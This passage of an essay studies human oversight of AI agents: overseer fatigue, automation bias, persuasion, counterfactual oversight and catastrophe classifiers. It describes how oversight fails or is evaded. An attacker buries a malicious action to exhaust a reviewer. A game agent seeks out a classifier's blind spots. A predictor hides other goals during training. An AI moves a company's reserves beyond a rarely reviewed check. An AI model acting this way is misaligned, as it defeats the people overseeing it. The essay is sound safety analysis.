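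He also mentions a paper on a "contracting paradox", in which paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI gets more accurate. This could happen if, for example, a clerk's only reward for checking payments is a bonus for each bad one she catches. Suppose checking a payment properly takes effort she values at €1. If one payment in 100 is bad, the bonus has to be at least €100 to make checking worth her while, and if one in 10,000 is bad, it has to be at least €10,000. A salary avoids the bonus but gives her no extra reason to look closely.

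### Following advice that is wrong

Even a rested expert may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while those without it responded to 97%. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

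Experts do better, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists may be more careful at work, where patients are waiting for the results. But wrong suggestions were common in the experiment, and people tend to check a machine less when it rarely errs.

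These experiments test whether overseers catch errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they supply values, specifically whether they would correct an AI that discriminates. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but some remained because the professionals' own biases still affected their choices.

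The Commission's two summaries of the project differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed unfair advice as readily as fair advice. Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an AI makes 100 recommendations, 30 of them discriminatory, and that an overseer rejects half of each kind. She looks independent because she overrules the AI 50 times, but she has accepted 15 discriminatory recommendations and rejected 35 sound ones, and whatever she put in their place depends on her own prejudices. A company that measured only how often its staff overrule the AI would think that she was doing well.

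In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. This is sensible, but it weakens the hope that a person brings the right values simply by being human. The clerk would need to know that the company wants small suppliers treated decently, and to believe that nobody will blame her for the lost discount.

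The experiment was short and compared people who saw different recommendations, so it can't show whether months of biased advice would change what an overseer thinks is fair.

### Changing the overseer's mind

AI systems can change people's opinions when someone sets them up to do it. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

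In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A clerk overseeing an AI agent can check one claim about a supplier, but if the agent gives her fifteen reasons to delay a payment, she will probably check one or two and take the rest on trust.

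In both projects the AI was trying to persuade people, whereas an invoice agent's task is to pay invoices. The results therefore show how much influence is possible, but give little evidence of how much occurs in an ordinary working day. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to ordinary work, in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that only suggested the next few words, favouring one side. They were more likely to take that side in their posts, and in a survey afterwards their stated opinions had also moved towards it. Many didn't notice the assistant's slant.

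The researchers measured opinions right after the writing, so the shift may have worn off by the next day. A clerk who reads the agent's summaries every day would be exposed to its influence repeatedly, but no experiment has run long enough to show whether the effects add up.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that overseeing AI wears away the abilities it requires. Automation gives people fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge of the work. They lose track of what the system is doing, and then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed the tests. Lisanne Bainbridge had warned about the loss of skill in industrial plants. Mitchell and colleagues add an explanation of how the damage could feed back into the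 AI.

Developers use people's approvals to judge and train their systems. An alert overseer might reject a thin plan that a tired one would approve because it reads well. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make the next overseer less careful, so her approvals are an even weaker guide to what she would want if she were paying attention. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the developer counts approvals without considering how carefully people gave them.

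The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a possibility, and nobody has yet observed it from end to end. Their main claim also goes further than its evidence. They cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were using AI to write, not checking its work. For doctors, the Polish and Norwegian results point in different directions. It is fair to say that oversight may degrade the overseer, and that companies are assigning the job without finding out whether it does.

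One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to form good habits. The first point is stronger, since the Norwegian doctors seem to have coped well enough with a tool that came and went.

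Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving requests for six hours. Hossain's volunteers did better when the prompt spelled out the consequences, which suggests that tools help a little more than Mitchell and colleagues allow.

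The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that developers usually align AI by training it on people's preferences. People prefer fluent and agreeable answers, including ones that make them less critical. If tired raters supply the preferences, the training can't make up for their tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues would accept preference training if developers audited approvals against a separate measure of how good the oversight was.

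### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies, from enforced breaks to planted errors. They label two as their own new proposals: tracking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Most of the others have some research behind them, though usually from other kinds of work.

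Deliberate friction perhaps has the most direct support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about meals with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make an initial decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. But the friction mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants liked these designs less. If a company lets staff choose their own settings, many will probably turn the friction off.

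Mackworth's older experiments support rotation and breaks. Practice without AI is harder to assess. It helped Parasuraman's volunteers in the flight simulator, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice for endoscopists. But the Polish doctors were already doing something similar. In the second period, they did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) with the AI switched off, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If the AI did cause the drop, working without it nearly half the time wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Perhaps practice works only with feedback, for example if a later check shows the doctor what she missed.

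A company could monitor the overseer for signs that she needs a break, such as spending less time on each review while approving as much as before. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data against her. She could learn to wait thirty seconds before clicking, which would increase her recorded review time without making her reviews any better. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating roles, so that the person who approves an agent's work isn't the one who benefits from it. That seems right in general, but I know of no experiment that has tested it with AI agents, or that has tested any of these remedies on agents' overseers for months at a time.

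### When the person and the AI agree

Suppose the remedies work and the clerk stays alert. After a year, she and the agent agree on nearly every payment, including those where a discount conflicts with a supplier's rent. Her manager may conclude that the agent has learned her values, but they could also agree because she has adopted the agent's.

A small model makes the problem clear. Let *h* be the weight the clerk gives to a supplier's need, and *a* the weight the agent gives it, both between 0 and 1. Each week she moves a fraction *α* of the way towards the agent, and the agent moves a fraction *β* of the way towards her. The gap shrinks every week by a factor of 1 − *α* − *β*, and they end up together at

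(*βh* + *αa*) / (*α* + *β*),

where *h* and *a* are the weights they started with. Say she starts at 0.8 and the agent at 0.2. If both move equally fast, they meet at 0.5. If she moves three times as fast, they meet at 0.35. If the agent doesn't learn from her at all, she ends up at 0.2. In all three cases they finish in perfect agreement, so the agreement can't tell the manager which of them moved.

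Real people don't drift this smoothly, and some won't drift at all. But there is reason to expect the agent to change less than the clerk who oversees it. She sees the agent's output all day, but its developer trains one model for a great many customers and may never hear from her. Her corrections therefore hardly affect the model unless her company stores them and feeds them back.

An AI system can also pick up a bias from people, amplify it and pass it back to them. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People answered "sad" slightly more often, in about 53% of cases. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency and answered "sad" in about 65%. When new participants worked with the algorithm, their own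 judgements became more biased. An outsider would have seen growing agreement between people and the algorithm, but only because people's judgements had moved towards the algorithm's larger bias.

When a clerk and an AI agent come to agree more over time, a company can find out which of them changed if it recorded the clerk's decisions before the agent arrived. For example, the clerk first decides 100 past cases, and the company seals her answers. The agent then decides the same cases and matches her on 70. A year later both decide the cases again and agree on 95. If the agent has learned from her, both sets of new answers should be close to her old ones. If her new answers match only 70 of her old ones and the agent's match 72, she is the one who changed.

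The clerk might have changed for good reasons. The agent may have pointed out that late payment harms large suppliers' employees too, and she may be right to give that some weight. The test can't show whether her reasons are good, so someone has to ask her for them. It would also help to give the same cases to a colleague who hasn't worked with the agent, since the whole office may have become stricter during a bad year. Both checks require the clerk, or somebody like her, to answer without the agent present, which a person who had merged with an AI could never do.

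## Systems that predict the overseer's answer and seldom ask

When a clerk decides a hundred cases without the agent, her manager gets a record of her own judgement. A program could also learn from that record to predict her answer on each new payment. It could act on its predictions and ask her about only a few payments. She would no longer have to be there whenever the agent acts, and she could spend an hour on a decision she would otherwise make in 21 seconds.

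### The counterfactual loop

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes this arrangement in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it goes through these steps:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, say 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, it sends the case to the person with the relevant context. She can take hours or days to answer.
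3. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, it predicts the answer she would eventually give if it had come up heads.
4. It acts on the prediction as if she had given that answer.

The loop is "counterfactual" because the system nearly always acts on an answer that nobody gave. Even when the coin comes up heads, the system pays without waiting for the clerk's reply, which may come days later. She therefore neither approves payments beforehand nor shuts the system off. Her answers matter because they improve later predictions.

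At a rate of 0.001%, a system that makes a million decisions a day consults her 10 times, which gives her 48 minutes for each case in an eight-hour day. Checking all million decisions at 90 seconds each would take more than 3,000 people. Fan-out no longer limits oversight, because the number of consultations depends on the coin and not on how often the machines need help.

The company's invoice agent makes far fewer decisions, so if it consulted the clerk on a random 0.001% of them, it would ask her only three or four times a year. At 0.5%, she would get about 34 payments a week and have more than an hour for each.

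Christiano wants a person involved because people can't write down everything they care about. A system told to buy any asset it expects to be worth more tomorrow might buy one that a court is about to freeze, or one that the system's owner would find unethical. A good predictor could tell that the owner would object, even if nobody had thought to write a rule. It might also predict that the clerk would pay the contractor before her rent is due. The proposal thus addresses the harder of the overseer's two jobs, supplying values.

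He gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. Asking occasionally keeps the person in practice, since someone who steps in very rarely may forget what she is supposed to do. It also supplies training data. A weak predictor may have to consult the person regularly, but a capable one may need little data. For example, someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen any boxes dropped.

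Christiano thinks staying sharp requires very little, and that a few careful reviews a day, or even a month, could be enough. That may be too optimistic, since regular work without AI may not have been enough to maintain the Polish endoscopists' skills. But thinking about one case for 48 minutes is probably much better practice than watching a screen.

He also suggests a test of whether the predictions are good enough. The clerk gives a quick answer on each of 200 payments, and the system predicts what she would say after thinking about each for an hour. She then spends an hour on each payment and answers again. If the system's predictions match these considered answers more often than her quick answers do, it is hard to argue that she should be approving payments quickly.

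### What a random sample shows

A predictor often fails because the cases it handles in use differ from those it was trained on. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that choosing training cases at random from the system's decisions solves this problem. The system can't identify these cases in advance, because the choice comes after it has decided. The training cases are then a fair sample of all the cases, so a system that does well on them must do well on the rest. Careful engineers already do something similar when they keep labelling a random share of the data after a system goes into use.

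But the guarantee is about averages. If *n* random checks find no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten consultations a day make 3,650 a year, so a year with no mistakes found shows only that the error rate is probably below roughly 0.08%. At a million decisions a day, that still allows up to about 820 wrong ones. A company might accept this for orders of printer paper, but not if one wrong decision could empty its bank account.

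Random checks are even less useful against rare disasters. If one decision in a million is disastrous, the system makes about one such decision a day, and the coin picks one of these for review only once every 274 years on average. The clerk would have to rely on the predictor to recognise a kind of case that had never been reviewed.

### An experiment with Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to teach a program to recognise catastrophes by imitating a person. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on three Atari games, and defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt.

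A classifier trained on the researcher's decisions then took over the blocking, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

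Agents with no overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so the counts of zero are impressive. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

The researchers also tried penalising an agent for catastrophes without blocking them, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent would forget what it had learned about the penalty after avoiding the bottom of the screen for long enough, and would then go there again. The classifier therefore had to stay in place permanently.

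Road Runner was harder because the agent could lose a life at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier prevented nearly all deaths at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The classifier didn't stop the agent, presumably because this looked unlike the deaths it had been trained on.

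Saunders and colleagues then found mistakes in the labels on the 20,000 frames of training data. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A program that imitates a person also copies her mistakes, but correcting her answers once improves every later decision. The agent's discovery is more worrying, because an agent that keeps trying things will eventually find cases that the classifier gets wrong, and it will learn to seek them out if they earn more reward. An invoice agent trained to collect discounts could likewise learn to seek out cases where the system mispredicts the clerk's answer.

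### Rarer disasters take more watching

The person must watch until she has seen enough catastrophes to train the classifier. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes with a formula equivalent to

*C* = *t* × *N* / *f*,

where *t* is the time per judgement, *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and *f* is the share of observations that are catastrophes. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the classifier needed 120 catastrophes, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe.

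The table compares this with a Pong agent that has already learned to avoid the catastrophe and the invoice agent at 90 seconds per payment. The figure of 120 examples for invoices comes from Pong and is surely too low, because a forged bill is harder to recognise than a paddle near the bottom of a screen.

| Agent | One catastrophe in | Hours of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 166 | 4.4 |
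| Pong, experienced agent | 100,000 | 2,700 |
| Invoice agent | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Better invoice agent | 10,000 | 30,000 |

An overseer would have to watch the experienced Pong agent for about 110 days without a break to teach a program one very simple rule. One clerk would have to watch the better invoice agent for about 16 years. When an agent is ten times safer, training a replacement for its overseer takes ten times as long, because she spends nearly all her time looking at harmless actions. The formula also assumes that she stays accurate throughout, although people miss more targets when targets are rare.

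The scheme also requires that the person have time to step in, which rules out tasks that are unavoidably fast. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that someone could prevent at the last moment. Some catastrophes can't be prevented that late, such as a company running out of money in June because of a bad contract it signed in January.

### Looking for disasters instead of waiting

A company could shorten the time a person has to watch an agent by making catastrophes more common in the training data. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano proposes a game between the agent and an adversary, a second program that invents situations in which the agent might do something unacceptable. A judge reviews what the agent does in each situation. If the agent does something unacceptable, it trains on that mistake and the game repeats. The agent starts real work only when the adversary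 can no longer make it fail.

If one invented payment in ten were bad, the clerk could collect her 120 examples in 30 hours instead of 3,000. But invented cases are not a fair sample of real payments. An agent may learn to reject every forgery the adversary can think of and still pay one devised by a more inventive fraudster, so a company would need random checks as well as invented disasters. Christiano himself doubts that the game can succeed without other techniques, and warns that a powerful AI might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge.

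Researchers have since predicted human decisions outside games. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent use their data. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. For users whose past decisions it hadn't seen, accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four examples raised it by 10.8%. People's preferences were fairly consistent within a given context and resembled other people's, which helps explain why so few examples could help.

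Even so, a confident prediction was wrong about once in 18 times. The model also predicts the decisions people make, which may not be the ones they would make after thinking. A program that always predicted "approve" would have been right about 86% of Anthropic's testers when they saw a planted dangerous command, and would have protected none of them. The hour of thought in Christiano's proposal is therefore essential: a company that trains a predictor on hurried clicks gets an automatic version of a hurried clerk. (Automatic approval in coding tools partly avoids this by checking actions against a written list.)

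Robotics has moved in the same direction. Earlier methods generally relied on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and correct it. In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), a second learning agent decides when to take over, what the robot should do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over if both fail, but must therefore keep watching, which is the job Bainbridge described.

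### How often to ask

The coin toss determines at random when the clerk is asked. Other systems try to make better use of a reviewer's attention by asking about the actions that look riskiest. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by Emre Turan, an independent researcher, takes this approach and treats attention as a budget. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system asked for approval whenever the score reached a threshold.

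The threshold for asking depends on how bad each mistake is. Turan set the penalty for allowing an action that should be blocked at 50 and the penalty for a needless question at 1. If every action is either safe or should be blocked, the system should ask whenever the chance that an action should be blocked exceeds 1/50, or 2%. The model's estimate was above 2% for most of these actions, so asking about nearly everything gave the lowest expected penalty.

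That is only the best policy if the reviewer never tires. Turan assumes that she catches everything up to a certain number of reviews, *C*, and then gets worse. After *ℓ* reviews her reliability is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, but her catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. If the system asks her about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. With the best threshold, it asks about 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through.

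An attacker could exploit a reviewer like this by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the same simulation, when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it referred 26%, the reviewer missed nothing until after around 100.

These figures come from a formula and don't measure how fast real people tire. Turan points out that any reviewer who gets steadily worse would produce a similar result. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, and two thirds of the actions in the simulation are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The useful principle is that every question, even one answered yes, uses up attention that a later question may need.

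### The price of a reliability target

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much review a company must pay for to make an agent reliable enough. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the AI reads a patient's record, answers a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan, and states how confident it is. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

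The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of cases the system accepts without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate by themselves, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of audits right. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%.

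Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which were so uninformative that the method could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

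No clinicians took part, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would be right 90% of the time. If clinicians were right only 70% of the time and the thresholds stayed the same, the estimated reliability would fall from 85.6% to about 80% for Sonnet 5, and from 82.8% to 75% for GPT-5.4, just below the target. Accuracy below 90% is quite possible, because clinicians would get the cases the AI found hardest, and they might be tired or inclined to accept its answer.

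The assumption also means that no threshold could make the arrangement more than 90% reliable, since reviewing every case would only match the clinicians' own reliability. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases for review, partly because the researchers required each threshold to beat its target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. For this target, that meant reaching the clinicians' limit of 90%.

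Asking when the AI is unsure is usually a better use of attention than asking at random, but it never reveals a mistake that the AI makes confidently. The clerk could spend most of her week on payments the system is unsure about and keep a day for payments chosen at random. If she found many mistakes in the random ones, the company would know it couldn't trust the system's confidence.

### Situations nobody has judged before

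Predictions are least reliable when something new happens. Suppose a government imposes sanctions overnight on a country where some of the company's suppliers bank. The clerk has never had to decide whether to pay suppliers affected by sanctions. Christiano points out that a predictor can adapt if it has information about the change and can work out how she would respond. A strong predictor might read the news and stop the payments, but a weak one would see ordinary invoices from familiar suppliers and predict that she would approve them.

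The coin corrects this slowly. At 0.001%, the system makes an average of 100,000 decisions of the new kind before it consults anyone about one. The average is the same however common the new kind is, though a rarer kind takes longer to reach 100,000. With the invoice agent's 0.5% coin, the average is 200 payments.

The system could instead ask whenever a case looks unfamiliar. ThriftyDAgger, one of the earlier robot-learning methods that *UniIntervene++* builds on, bases interventions on novelty and risk. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a person could rest while a game agent stays in familiar rooms, and return before it enters a new one. But they add that a program that decides when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The program has to detect that it is missing information, which is hard in the sanctions case because the invoices look the same as last week's. For changes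 like this, it is probably safer for a person who reads the news to tell the system to start asking.

### One mistake in many places

Human overseers differ in the mistakes they make. If a hundred companies each have a clerk with a 5% chance of misjudging some new kind of invoice, about five clerks will probably get it wrong, and the others may notice. If one predictor replaces all hundred clerks, there is a 5% chance that every company gets it wrong on the same day. The average number of mistakes is the same, but no clerks are left to notice them. San Francisco's power cut caused trouble for a similar reason, because hundreds of cars needed an answer to the same question at once.

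A second check helps only if it catches some bad payments that the first misses. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of bad payments together miss 1%, while two copies of the same predictor still miss 10%. Two different models trained on the same clerk's answers would miss between 1% and 10%, because both would learn to miss the kinds of bad payments she misses.

A predictor can also make its own predictions come true by influencing the person's answer. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the person must answer without influence from the prediction. So the clerk shouldn't see what the system did with a payment until she has given her own answer. Answering first would also make one of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions more useful. They propose tracking whether an overseer disagrees with the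 agent less and less often, which could mean that she has started giving in. If she answers first, she can't be giving in on that case, although the agent may still have changed her views over time.

Hiding the prediction from her isn't enough if other companies use similar systems. A commenter on Dai's post worries that predictors could learn from events that other predictors have influenced. Suppose hundreds of companies' agents delay payments to small contractors because each predicts that its clerk would accept the delay. Late payment becomes normal, and clerks who would once have objected start to accept it, so the predictions turn out to be right only because all the agents acted on them.

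### Whose answer to predict

The clerk, the owner and the contractor may each give a different answer about the same payment, even after an hour's thought. Turan tried to measure how much reviewers disagree about risk, using a language model instead of people to play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

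Turan reports their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is how often two reviewers agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree if they picked labels at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure luck gives 0. If luck alone would make them agree 40% of the time, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agree about 71% of the time, since 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 ≈ 0.71. By convention this counts as moderate agreement. It is weak evidence about human reviewers, because the instructions gave the three characters different attitudes to risk, but a company's own staff may well differ in the same way.

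When staff disagree, a system that always predicts the most likely answer gives the majority's answer. If 60% would pay the contractor first and 40% would take the discount, it pays the contractor every time. It also looks bad when the company tests it, because it matches a randomly chosen member of staff only 60% of the time, although no system could do better on that question.

The counterfactual loop has the advantage that its overseer can be a group, because it consults people so rarely and can wait for the answer. Christiano mentions a whole democracy as an extreme example. A company could send its ten cases to a panel that includes the clerk, the owner and someone who speaks for small suppliers, and have them argue until they agree or vote. The system would then predict the panel's decision. The company still has to choose who sits on the panel, but it makes that choice openly and only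 once.

### Whether the AI goes along with it

Christiano concedes that every kind of oversight depends on the AI "going along with it". An AI flexible enough to run a company would have many chances to bypass the person, so its designers must either make that impossible or, more likely, make sure it has no motive to try. The counterfactual loop doesn't change this. He thinks the predictor adds only slightly to the many things that can already fail, such as the communication channel or the person's understanding. Because the loop takes little of the person's time, it can cover an AI's detailed plans, which makes it more likely to catch a plan to get rid of the overseer.

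The predictor might go wrong in ways that don't show up in the cases where the overseer is consulted. Dai points out that training may produce a system that aims at something other than accurate prediction but behaves identically during training. Even a system that does aim to predict the overseer could be dangerous if it only approximates her, since it might reason like her but have different values.

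The overseer may eventually be unable to judge the cases at all. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano compares her to an amateur chess player who studies a stronger player's move for hours until she understands it. This works while the gap in ability is small. When the gap is larger, Christiano expects the overseer to need help from other AI systems, and he expects her part to shrink as each generation helps evaluate the next, until "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior".

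The random coin gives some protection against an AI that misbehaves often, because the AI can't tell which decisions the clerk will review, but almost none against an AI that needs to misbehave only once. If such an AI moved the company's reserves to an account that only it controlled, there would be a one in 100,000 chance of that decision being selected for review, and even then the clerk would see it only after the money had gone.
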